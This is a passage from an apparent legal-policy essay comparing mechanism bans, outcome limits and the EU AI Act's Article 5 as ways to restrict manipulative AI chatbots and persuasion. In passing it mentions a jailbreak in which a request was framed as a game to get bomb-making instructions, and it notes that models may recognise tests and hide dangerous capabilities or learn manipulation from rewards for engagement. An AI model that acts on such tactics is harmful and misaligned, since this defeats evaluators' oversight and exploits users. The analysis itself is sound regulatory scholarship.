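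The act's priorities differ from the risk ranking by El-Sayed and colleagues. It restricts memory, which they place in their lowest-risk group, so a chatbot might not be able to use a student's mention of their dyslexia from last week. It has no item on defaults or decoy options, which they rank as riskier. Privacy may explain the memory clause. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's health.

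Some items also apply to role-play. New York's item (a) extends to a "fictional individual or character" and, unlike Oregon's goodbye clause, makes no exception for output the user asks for. It could therefore prohibit a history lesson in which the chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln.

Despite its name, the act covers more than companions. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". On its face, this includes general-purpose assistants, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles the point. The act exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer-service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant that a student uses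 for research would not qualify.

The age rules make the ban broader still. An operator may provide the listed features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor. An operator that checks nobody's age therefore can't provide them to anyone, including adults. Until the attorney general's rules are in place, a user's own word is enough only if the user claims to be under 18. Operators must offer more than one way to check, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Some minors may still get access, because a "covered minor" is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. If a fifteen-year-old gets past a reasonable check, the operator has probably complied.

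Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The remedies include injunctions, damages, repayment of profits, destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each affected minor counted as one, a feature offered to 10,000 minors could cost an operator $250 million, but if the feature counted as one, the maximum would be $25,000. The text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, but Bot Mutiny also mentions a news report that gave 1 June and notes that an approval memo may have changed the date.

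An operator could also dispute what the act prohibits. The definition covers "design features" that generate a listed output "at any point" during an interaction. Language models vary their answers, so almost any of them will eventually flatter somebody. The attorney general could argue that one flattering reply is enough to violate the act, and the operator could argue that one reply isn't a design feature. The operator's reading seems more workable, but it would require evidence about how often the chatbot flatters people or how the operator built it.

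### Testing the ban on flattery

The act doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy". Suppose a fifteen-year-old shows a chatbot a short story with good dialogue and a weak ending, and asks for comments. Here are three invented replies.

- "Finishing a story is hard, and you've done it. The dialogue sounds natural, but the ending needs work."
- "This is a wonderful story. Don't change a word."
- "You're the most gifted writer of your age anywhere. Your teachers won't understand work this good."

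The reply about the gifted writer is flattery on any ordinary reading. If it discourages the student from asking a teacher for help, it might also breach item (j). The reply that criticises the ending should be lawful because its praise is accurate. But if it began with "I think", the attorney general could call it a personal opinion under item (c), even though the phrase hardly makes it more manipulative.

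When a chatbot tells a writer "Don't change a word" of a story, it is difficult to decide whether the praise is flattery. El-Sayed and colleagues describe flattery between people as insincere praise, but they also hold that AI systems have no mental states. If so, no chatbot can praise anyone sincerely, and a test of sincerity would prohibit all praise from chatbots. A court could instead ask whether the story deserved the compliment, but it would then have to judge the story's quality.

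Sycophancy is easier to test. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as adjusting an answer to match the user's view, whether or not it is correct. A regulator could submit the same story 200 times, saying in half of the requests that the writer is proud of it and in the other half that the writer thinks it is bad. If the chatbot calls the story wonderful in 90 of the 100 replies to the first version and 20 of the 100 replies to the second, its praise depends on the writer's opinion. A single reply of "This is a wonderful story" can't show this. So a regulator has to measure at least one mechanism statistically, much as it would measure an effect, although this test needs no human participants and would cost very little.

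Without a definition or an official test, operators have to guess which behavior is prohibited. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An operator facing a $25,000 penalty per violation might remove most praise for minors or stop serving them. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a technology industry group's warning that teenagers could lose tutoring tools.

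### What other states have done

New York's earlier companion law relied on disclosure. Since November 2025, it has required operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). By September 2026, twelve states had companion-chatbot laws. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol, and ten add duties towards minors (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

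Those duties generally require "reasonable measures" against things like emotional manipulation or rewards for staying online. As introduced, Washington's *HB 2225* required operators to prohibit manipulative engagement techniques outright, so one guilt-inducing message could have been a breach. The Washington State Legislature later changed this to a duty to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit" them, while New York kept the stricter form. Washington's change gives a good defence to an operator that tests its chatbot and corrects what it finds.

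Washington's law also covers fewer products. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists general virtual assistants and narrowly tailored educational tools among the law's exclusions. The bill as introduced referred to "excessive praise" and tied it to what the praise was "designed to foster". That wording would probably allow a chatbot to say "Don't change a word" but not to call the user the most gifted writer anywhere. The drawback is that someone has to prove what the praise was for.

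Connecticut instead forbids operators to offer an AI companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" specified harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues explain. This resembles a limit on tested capability, except that the law defines the capability by the type of interaction rather than by how effective the interaction is. The law could be very strict, since a general-purpose model is capable of most kinds of conversation unless the operator reliably blocks them.

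California's law of September 2026, which OpenAI supported, combines several approaches to regulation. LaCasse reports that it bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires safety assessments, testing and independent audits, which are forms of management-based regulation. It also sets time limits for minors, according to CalMatters. A time limit restricts exposure whatever technique the chatbot uses, so it would reduce the use of pleas and teasers without anyone having to define them.

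### Banning the training data

All of these laws apply to what a finished chatbot does. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany instead proposed "datarails", legal limits on what developers may use to train a model. Lawmakers would bar developers from training models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, including work on loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain) and on how the framing of a choice affects decisions.

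He argues that the work of controlling outputs never ends, because developers have to anticipate every trick that might get round the controls. He describes a hacker who got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by presenting the request as a game. He thinks it is simpler to remove dangerous material before training than to stop a model from ever using it. Some manipulation is also hard to recognise in any single output, which is the same problem that small steps pose for a list of banned messages.

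Skladany answers the objection that existing models have already been trained on the research by saying that retraining is expensive but possible. To enforce the ban, he suggests that developers document what they removed and disclose random samples of their data, while officials and paid hackers try to extract the removed knowledge. He would allow exceptions for medical research and for educational tools kept separate from other systems, and he expects lawmakers to extend the list as research advances. He concedes that a model might infer human weaknesses from ordinary communication, but doesn't think this excuses developers from acting now.

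That concession probably weakens his argument more than he admits. People used guilt and false urgency long before economists studied them, and novels, advertisements and online arguments are full of both. A model could learn to write "Please don't leave, I need you!" from romantic fiction without seeing any academic research. Developers can also teach manipulation by accident if they reward a model for keeping users online and pleading works. Skladany cites no experiment in which removing the research made a model less manipulative.

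The ban would also weaken safety. El-Sayed and colleagues propose giving language models definitions of manipulative mechanisms to help detect them, and a model trained without text about framing or anchoring might be worse at this. It would also be less able to explain to a user why a sales offer seems tempting. Banning rewards for engagement during training looks like a better option, because it removes a reason for the model to learn manipulation but leaves it able to recognise manipulation by others.

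### Keeping the list up to date

One argument for mechanism bans is that the underlying psychology changes slowly, which is a reply to the usual objection that operators will change their techniques faster than legislatures can ban them. Most of the mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues list are much older than chatbots, and a ban on flattery will still apply to chatbots in ten years. But broad terms like "flattery" last because they are vague. Oregon's description of distress at a goodbye is clearer but easier for operators to evade. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for testable requirements based on concrete product features, which would give operators clearer notice but need updating more often.

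A legislature can delegate the updating. New York's item (h) lets the attorney general add features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or are deceptive as to minors. An honest but badly skewed set of default options would probably not qualify. Colorado's attorney general also proposed rules in August 2026, before that state's law took effect.

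Another solution is to add a general clause. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* describes Washington's list of manipulative techniques as non-exhaustive, so a court could apply the law to a technique that nobody had thought of. European consumer law has long combined a blacklist with general prohibitions, an approach that also fits Kaplow's reasoning about recurring and unusual tactics. But a general clause gives operators less warning, and courts may be reluctant to use it against common practices. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus complained that Washington's list left out the chatbot's use of "I", which he considers the most powerful technique. A judge would be unlikely to read that into a list of examples, because doing so would prohibit nearly every chatbot on the market.

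Even an incomplete list can help if the techniques it still allows are weaker or less objectionable than the ones it bans. They may not be weaker, since the teaser kept people online longer than the plea did. Someone concerned mainly with process harm might still prefer the teaser, because exploiting curiosity seems milder than exploiting guilt. But anyone concerned with how long people stay would want New York's attorney general to add the teaser under item (h). The best evidence for adding it would be an experiment measuring its effect, so keeping a list of banned mechanisms up to date may depend on measuring outcomes.

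## The case for limiting outcomes

The main attraction of an outcome limit is that it covers techniques the legislature has never heard of. A cap on how long goodbye replies keep people online would have applied to the teaser from the law's first day, without anyone having to notice the technique, describe it or ask an attorney general to add it to a list.

A model may learn some of these techniques without anyone designing them. If a developer rewards a model for how long users stay or how much they spend, training will favour whatever increases that time or spending, and the developer may not know what the model has learned to do. Drafters can't write a ban on a technique that nobody can describe, but comparing the model's users with a control group could still reveal its effect.

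An outcome limit also leaves the firm to find a safe design, since it knows the system best and can test replies on its own users. A mechanism ban gives the firm a reason to use those tests to find lawful replies that keep people from leaving as effectively as the banned ones, while an outcome limit gives it a reason to find replies that let people leave and still like the product.

Supporters add that people care about outcomes. A parent whose child is still talking to an AI companion at two in the morning worries about the lost sleep, and probably has no opinion on whether flattery or curiosity caused it. The argument is weaker when the law caps only a step towards the harm. Even emissions limits do this, since they cap pollution rather than illness.

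### Testing what customers understand

*Performance-Based Consumer Law* (Willis, 2015) is the fullest legal statement of the position. It starts from the failure of rules that tell firms what to disclose or which product terms to avoid. Willis quotes the former head of a credit card company: "Tell me the rules, and then I'll outsmart you all." When AT&T added an arbitration clause to its customer contracts, it used market tests to design an envelope and cover letter that would keep most customers from reading the clause. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, have escaped legal definitions by making loans slightly larger or longer than the definitions cover.

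Court orders and settlements can fail in the same way. Agencies often dictate in detail how a firm that deceived its customers must redesign its marketing. In a 2017 follow-up, Willis argued that firms can now obey such orders meticulously and still deceive people (abstract in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*).

Her alternative is a comprehension standard, under which a firm has to show, by testing its customers, that enough of them understand the main costs and risks of what they are buying. Her example is the fee a bank charges when a customer overdraws an account with a debit card. The law might require that at least 80% of the people who pay the fee knew it existed, and how much it was, when they decided to make the purchase. The bank could meet the target any way it liked, including by dropping the fee.

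A suitability standard instead tests whether customers use the product in a way that fits their circumstances. Willis would use it where people don't want to study the product or where teaching them isn't worth the cost. The US Food and Drug Administration already applies a similar test before it lets shops sell a medicine without a prescription. The manufacturer runs a trial to see whether the people who choose the medicine have the condition it treats and follow the label. The agency has rejected applications when 24% of people chose the medicine wrongly and accepted them when 5% did, without explaining either decision.

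Independent auditors would do the testing. The firm would pay the auditor, but the auditor would be assigned at random, so it would have less reason to please the firm. Willis wants to avoid a repeat of the mortgage crisis, when credit-rating agencies depended on the companies whose products they rated. The auditor would survey a random sample of recent customers at regular intervals. A firm that missed the target might have to repay some of its fees, and one that beat it might wait longer for its next test. Willis prefers graduated penalties and rewards because a simple pass mark gives firms no reason to exceed it.

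The method would be fairly easy to apply to an AI shopping assistant that sells subscriptions. An auditor could ask recent buyers what they will pay after the free trial, whether the subscription renews automatically and whether the seller pays the assistant a commission. If the target is for 80% of buyers to know about the commission and only 60% do, the operator fails, whether the assistant lied, flattered the buyers or mentioned the commission once in a long, friendly conversation.

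Unlike a cap on opinion shift, a comprehension standard does not limit how persuasive an assistant can be, provided that buyers know the important facts. Willis supports it mainly because people should be able to make their own decisions, which is close to what mechanism bans protect. But it would not protect a user who understands everything about a companion app and still pays for another month out of guilt. A suitability standard might cover that case, if the legislature could agree on what counts as unsuitable use of a companion.

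### Willis's replies to the objections

Willis expects firms to try to pass the tests without achieving their purpose. She doesn't mind if they publish the answers, because a customer who has learned them knows what the product costs. It is worse if firms teach customers to tick the right boxes without understanding the answers. When regulators first measured air pollution at ground level, factories built taller chimneys, and regulators then included chimney height in the calculation. To prevent similar evasion, Willis would mix in questions about things the firm doesn't do, phrase some questions in the negative and interview small samples of customers in depth.

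A chatbot makes one kind of evasion easier. The standard concerns what buyers knew when they decided, but the survey comes afterwards. The chatbot could explain the commission clearly just after the sale, which would raise the operator's score without helping anyone decide. To prevent this, an auditor would probably have to question some customers just before they confirm the purchase.

Another objection is that firms would turn away people who might fail the test, such as those who read poorly. Willis accepts that this would be a real problem if the test measured general literacy or fear of tests instead of the ability to choose well. She replies that disclosure rules already favour educated customers, and that testing random samples protects people who never complain. Poorer customers may also gain most when firms can no longer profit from confusion. After a 2009 US law restricted less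 visible credit card fees, people with low credit scores paid far less in such fees, while annual fees rose slightly for everyone.

Performance standards could also discourage new products, because people take time to understand them. Willis suggests that a firm could first meet a suitability standard, by steering a new product towards the people it suits, and switch to a comprehension standard once the public is familiar with the product. This may work less well for chatbots, because an operator can change the underlying model several times a year and users may never become familiar with it.

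There is little evidence on how firms would respond to outcome limits. The closest case that Willis describes is a 1973 settlement over Hawaiian Punch, a drink whose advertising had implied it was mostly fruit juice. The manufacturer had to keep educating consumers until, for example, 67% of all fruit-drink consumers or 95% of recent buyers knew that it contained less than 20% juice. The company took ten years to reach the 67% target, and by then only about 70% of recent buyers knew. Willis points out that it had little reason to hurry. The case shows that a regulator can set a comprehension target and measure progress towards it, but it is weak evidence of what firms would do if failure were expensive.

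Willis admits that regulators would probably spend more on enforcing such a system than they spend on disclosure and design rules. She proposes it as an experiment that would add to those rules rather than replace them. She also argues that the tests would be useful even if the standards failed, because regulators would learn what customers actually understand. American bank regulators knew by 2005 that borrowers with one kind of adjustable-rate mortgage were defaulting at a very high rate, but they waited another year to respond, and then issued only guidance and a pamphlet. Willis thinks they would have acted sooner if they had collected such data themselves and had a duty to review it.

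### Four ways to write the limit

A limit on AI persuasion has to specify what the test counts, what it compares the result with and who pays. The table gives one workable version of each of the four main types.

| Limit | What the test counts | Baseline | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift | Average movement on a 0–100 scale after a conversation | People who read a balanced summary of the same subject | The developer |
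| Share misled | Share of recent users who hold a listed false belief | A fixed target, so no control group | The operator |
| Rate of harm | Injuries or losses per million hours of use | Similar people who don't use the product | All operators, through a levy |
| Tested capability | Change in belief or behaviour when testers tell the model to manipulate | People who have no help from generative AI | The developer |

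Whether a model passes a limit on opinion shift can depend on the baseline. Suppose people move 10 points after talking to a model, 6 after reading a balanced summary and 0 if they do neither. The model's effect is 10 points compared with doing nothing but 4 compared with the summary, so it would breach a five-point cap only on the first baseline. The summary seems the better baseline because it subtracts what people would have learned anyway, although it doesn't fully answer the objection that a cap penalizes good arguments. The cost of testing also affects who should pay for it. If a trial costs $30,000 per topic, testing twenty topics costs $600,000, which a large developer can easily afford and a five-person company can't. The developer should therefore pay for testing the model, and an operator should have to test again only if it changes how the model argues.

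A limit on the share of people misled is closest to Willis's proposal. The main difficulty is setting the target. Ideally, a regulator would compare the costs and benefits of raising comprehension a little further, but Willis doubts that it could estimate them well at first. It could base the target on the median firm's results, but that achieves little in a market where nearly everyone is confused. Willis also suggests requiring roughly the level of comprehension that regulators can achieve in a laboratory. For AI, a regulator could have a plain chatbot sell the same subscription with a clear explanation, measure how many buyers understand it, and require operators to come close to that result. A fixed target also requires an operator to correct false beliefs that it didn't create. Willis accepts this because she thinks the law should "take consumers where it finds them".

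A cap on the rate of harm comes closest to addressing the public's worries, but its baseline is the hardest to set. Lonely people may be more likely to use companions and more likely to harm themselves whether or not they use one, so a simple comparison with non-users would overstate the harm the product causes. If the law counts harm per million users, an operator can improve its rate by signing up millions of people who hardly use the app, which is why the table uses hours. An operator could also lower its rate by excluding distressed users, some of whom might have benefited. A levy makes sense here because a small operator would have too few cases to measure, and no operator has the hospital records.

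A legislature could instead make operators pay for each injury and let them decide how to prevent it. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Willis describes this as the ultimate performance standard, but she objects that it takes effect after the harm and depends on who happens to sue.

Like a cap on opinion shift, a limit on tested capability can apply before the public has used the model. The limit depends on the model behaving in a test as it would when used by a manipulator, and this is becoming less certain. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Trials with ordinary participants are probably harder for a model to recognise than automated tests, but an instruction to manipulate someone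 may reveal that it is being tested.

### A warning that cut persuasion by half

The freedom to choose a method is valuable only if a mechanism ban would overlook some methods. A recent experiment suggests one that takes very little effort. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) asked 3,208 Americans for their views on a political topic and had them talk to a model instructed to change those views. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen topics with Grok 4.5.

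Before the conversation, randomly selected participants read a short warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also read that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Some participants in the second study also learned which side the model would argue for. Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Naming the side made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

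Under an outcome limit, a developer could add this warning and get credit for the result. A ban on one-sided arguments would give no credit, because the model's messages would be just as one-sided. Whether the credit would be enough depends on how the law expresses the cap. The reduction was about 2 points when pooled in points instead of percentages. If a model had an effect of 8 points, a warning that halves the effect would bring it down to 4, under a five-point cap, but a warning that removes 2 points would leave it at 6, still over the cap.

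A legislature could make the warning compulsory, but an operator that profits from persuasion could then display it at a moment when nobody reads it. In one experiment that Willis cites, a fifteen-second delay between a privacy reminder and the choice it concerned removed the reminder's effect. To stay under a cap, the same operator would need the warning to work.

The experiment covers only a single conversation about politics. People who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it, and Orchinik and Rand haven't yet tested whether the warning also weakens useful persuasion. The warning also wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to manipulation in itself, since the model's messages are still manipulative, only less effective.

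### Company thresholds and the EU code

The closest existing practice to an outcome limit is a type of capability threshold that AI companies set for themselves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes how it handles severe risks from its most advanced models. Under the current version, 3.1, of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

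Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for it. A spokesperson said the company tracks the capability with new evaluations that include human participants, as reported in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are part of this work.

Google can still release a model that reaches the threshold, but it must first add safeguards, such as further safety training and monitoring, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company then decides whether to release the model. It may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful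 one would in effect set the limit for the rest. A legal cap would hold every company to the same limit.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and the company committed not to deploy a model that still scored "high" in any of them after safeguards. On paper, this was stricter than Google's threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, replacing a capability limit with restrictions on conduct and use. It said it would address the risk through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

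The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that covers only the most capable models. It requires signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a way to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but by signing the code it committed to assessing manipulation for EU purposes.

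The code therefore requires each developer to set a limit but lets the developer decide where. Regulators can question a weak choice, but they have no common number to enforce. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such risk management remains voluntary. None of these measures would do much about companion apps, because an extra minute of chat after a goodbye isn't severe harm in Google's sense, and many of the apps' operators don't develop frontier models.

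### California's audits

California's law of September 2026, SB 1119, applies to companion apps. From 1 July 2027, an operator must carry out and document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters (2026). The assessment covers the chatbot's design, configuration and operation with respect to minors, and summarises the results of any evaluation of each harm the law lists. An independent auditor then reports on whether the operator has set up policies and practices to comply with the law and has followed them. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

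These duties are management-based because they concern how the operator studies and controls risk. The digest mentions no level of harm or persuasion at which an operator must withdraw a chatbot. If an assessment finds that a companion makes 3% of its teenage users more isolated, the operator has to record the finding and show what it did in response, but the digest gives no threshold for deciding whether 3% is too many. The law's time limits cap only exposure. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes another specific duty, which is to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

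An earlier version of the law came closer to an outcome limit. It would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". The standard set no numerical limit, but a court could have applied it even to an operator whose paperwork was all in order. The digest of the enacted law no longer mentions that duty. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can still sue, but only if the harm resulted from a violation of the law.

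The legislature also reduced what the state will learn. Earlier versions would have required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, and several would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. Now the attorney general can obtain a report only by requesting it with cause, and the report stays confidential. Regulators will therefore see few of the results they would need to choose a sensible cap later. Willis expected testing to provide this information even if the standards themselves failed. Gluck told Levy that other states might copy the law. If they do, they could fix this problem by requiring every operator to measure the same few outcomes in the same way and send the results to the regulator, without yet setting limits on those outcomes.

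## Requiring both a technique and a harm: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

A third position is that a law should prohibit an influence only if it uses an objectionable technique and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, serious harm. An AI companion's plea that the user ignores would be lawful because no serious harm followed. Sound nutritional evidence that led someone into an eating disorder would be lawful because the AI used no objectionable technique.

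The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires both a technique and a harm for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The elements of the ban

The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide Article 5 into four conditions, all of which must hold. They also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition.

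The condition about the practice is easy to meet, because it only requires someone to place an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. This covers a company that develops a companion app and a business that runs one. Releasing the system as open source does not exempt it. Scientific research is exempt, so a laboratory can study how people respond to subliminal stimuli. Product development is also exempt until the company tests its system in real-world conditions.

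The system must then use one of three types of technique. Subliminal techniques work through stimuli that people don't consciously perceive, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the Commission describes them as techniques designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses, and they can include techniques that people notice but can't resist. Making users feel too guilty to leave a companion chatbot could therefore qualify, even if they know it is software and haven't been deceived.

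Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission doesn't require that anybody intend the manipulation, because a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that happens to reward them. It makes an exception for behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the developer has taken appropriate precautions. It is similarly lenient towards a chatbot that makes up facts, if the developer has warned users about this and added safeguards, and if the chatbot isn't meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health or elections.

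The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows from the "material distortion" test in EU consumer law, under which a likely effect is enough. It normally considers the average member of the group the system targets, but lets authorities consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised.

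A controlled trial could show that an AI changed people's decisions, but not, on its own, that the AI impaired their ability to decide. Someone who hears a good argument for a cheaper pension also makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority would need evidence about the technique, or about what people understood, to distinguish impairment from persuasion by a good argument.

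The harm must be significant, and it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission lists considerations for judging significance, such as severity, duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. A bruise normally falls below the threshold, while encouragement of self-harm exceeds it. This part of the article is therefore an outcome limit, set as a standard rather than a number.

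Finally, the technique has to lead to the decision and the decision to the harm. The article requires this with the words "thereby causing" and "causes". The Commission adds that the link need only be plausible or reasonably likely, not certain. It also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Harm from outside factors that the company could neither foresee nor control doesn't count. A company that tests its product carefully therefore has a partial defence, which brings some management-based regulation into the ban.

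Article 5(1)(b) requires a particular type of victim instead of a particular technique. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that one of the Commission's examples is a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely adult would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

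### From intent to effect

The ban in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 applied only to systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort behaviour, as quoted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The Commission's example was an inaudible sound, tuned by AI, that would push truck drivers to drive for longer than was safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this bordered on the fantastical. They also pointed out that few vendors would admit to intending manipulation, and that a vendor could avoid the ban by selling a general-purpose system for customers to configure.

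The European Parliament pushed for a broader ban and got much of what it wanted in the final 2024 text. But that text also includes new conditions that make a breach harder to prove.

| | Proposal of 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Intent | Required | Not required if the technique has the effect of distorting behaviour |
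| Decision | No separate condition | Impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a different decision |
| Type of harm | Physical or psychological | Any type, including financial |
| Size of harm | Not specified | Significant |
| Victims | Individuals | Individuals and groups |
| Likelihood of harm | "Likely" | "Reasonably likely" |

The change from intent to effect probably matters most for AI, because a model can learn to plead with users without any employee wanting it to. The 2021 wording would have given the developer a strong defence in such a case, but under the final wording an authority can rely on the model's effect on people.

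### A shopping assistant and a companion

Suppose a shopping assistant earns a commission on certain products and hides this from its users. When someone asks for headphones, it recommends a sponsored pair for €64 as the best match and leaves out an equally good pair for €60. A company has put the assistant on the market, so the practice condition holds. Calling the sponsored pair the best match is misleading, which probably makes the technique deceptive. The authority could show a distortion by comparing what people buy with and without the sponsorship. The causal link is simple because the user loses €4 by following the recommendation.

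The case falls outside Article 5 because the harm isn't significant. If a million people each lose €4, the total is €4 million, and the Commission does take scale into account. But it also says effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case", which seems to rule out adding up trivial losses across many people.

Adding up one person's losses is more promising, because the Commission accepts that harm can accumulate. A household that orders groceries through the assistant three times a week and overpays by €4 each time loses €624 a year, which a poor family would notice. If the assistant steered people towards bad loans instead of headphones, a single recommendation might cause enough harm.

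The assistant may be unlawful even if Article 5 doesn't prohibit it, because consumer law and data protection law still apply. Recital 29 of the act says that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with applicable law. A hidden commission might not comply with that law.

Suppose a 24-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every evening for three months. The chatbot tells the user that their friends don't understand them, asks them to keep the conversations secret and pleads with them when they want to go out. The user stops seeing friends, cancels their therapy and later harms themselves. The harm is clearly significant. The technique also looks manipulative, and the Commission gives a similar example of an app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent on it. According to the law firm Arthur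 Cox, the Commission excludes from the ban companions that are designed to be engaging but don't manipulate or deceive, but this chatbot goes well beyond engaging design.

This case depends on the causal link. The operator would argue that the user was already depressed and might have withdrawn from friends anyway. The logs could help the authority, for instance if they showed that the user cancelled therapy the day after the chatbot advised doing so. Even then, the authority would have to connect the cancelled therapy to the self-harm.

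Because Article 5 also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", the authority doesn't have to prove what caused one person's injury if it can show that the product is reasonably likely to cause such injuries. In the Commission's view, the ban applies if a chatbot is capable of distorting some users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the developer hasn't taken appropriate measures to prevent it. The outcome might therefore depend on whether the operator tested for such effects and what it did if it found them, and an operator that had never tested would be in a weak position.

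If the user were fourteen, the authority could use Article 5(1)(b) and argue that the chatbot exploited a child's vulnerability. It would no longer have to prove that the chatbot used a listed technique, and the Commission would accept a lower level of harm as significant. The authority would still have to prove the causal link.

Under a mechanism ban, the authority would need much less evidence to prohibit both products. New York's act already forbids chatbots to encourage secrecy or self-isolation in minors, and a transcript could prove a violation. To enforce a ban on hidden commissions, the authority would need only the conversation and the contract with the seller. Under a cap on harm, it would have the same trouble proving harm in both cases as under Article 5, but it would not have to classify the technique.

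### Fewer harmless cases, but more to prove

Cumulative conditions are useful because each one excludes some conduct the legislature doesn't want to prohibit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 AI products use a manipulative technique, 100 cause significant harm, and 60 do both, with the technique causing the harm. A ban on the technique would cover all 300, including 240 that do no significant harm. A limit on harm would cover 100, including 40 that harm people in some other way. A law that requires both would cover only the 60.

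Whether this is an improvement depends partly on what counts as harm. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself would count the other 240 products as harmful too and think the law covers far too little, while someone who cares only about injuries would object that it does not cover 40 harmful products.

The disadvantage is that the authority has to prove every condition. Suppose it can prove the technique in 80% of cases, and the harm and its cause in 50%. If these chances are independent, it can prove both in 40% of cases, so it would win against 24 of the 60 products that use the technique and cause significant harm. Under a ban on the technique alone, it would win against 48 of the 60, but also against 192 of the 240 that use the technique without causing significant harm. Under a limit on harm alone, it would win against 30 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 that cause significant harm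 without using the technique.

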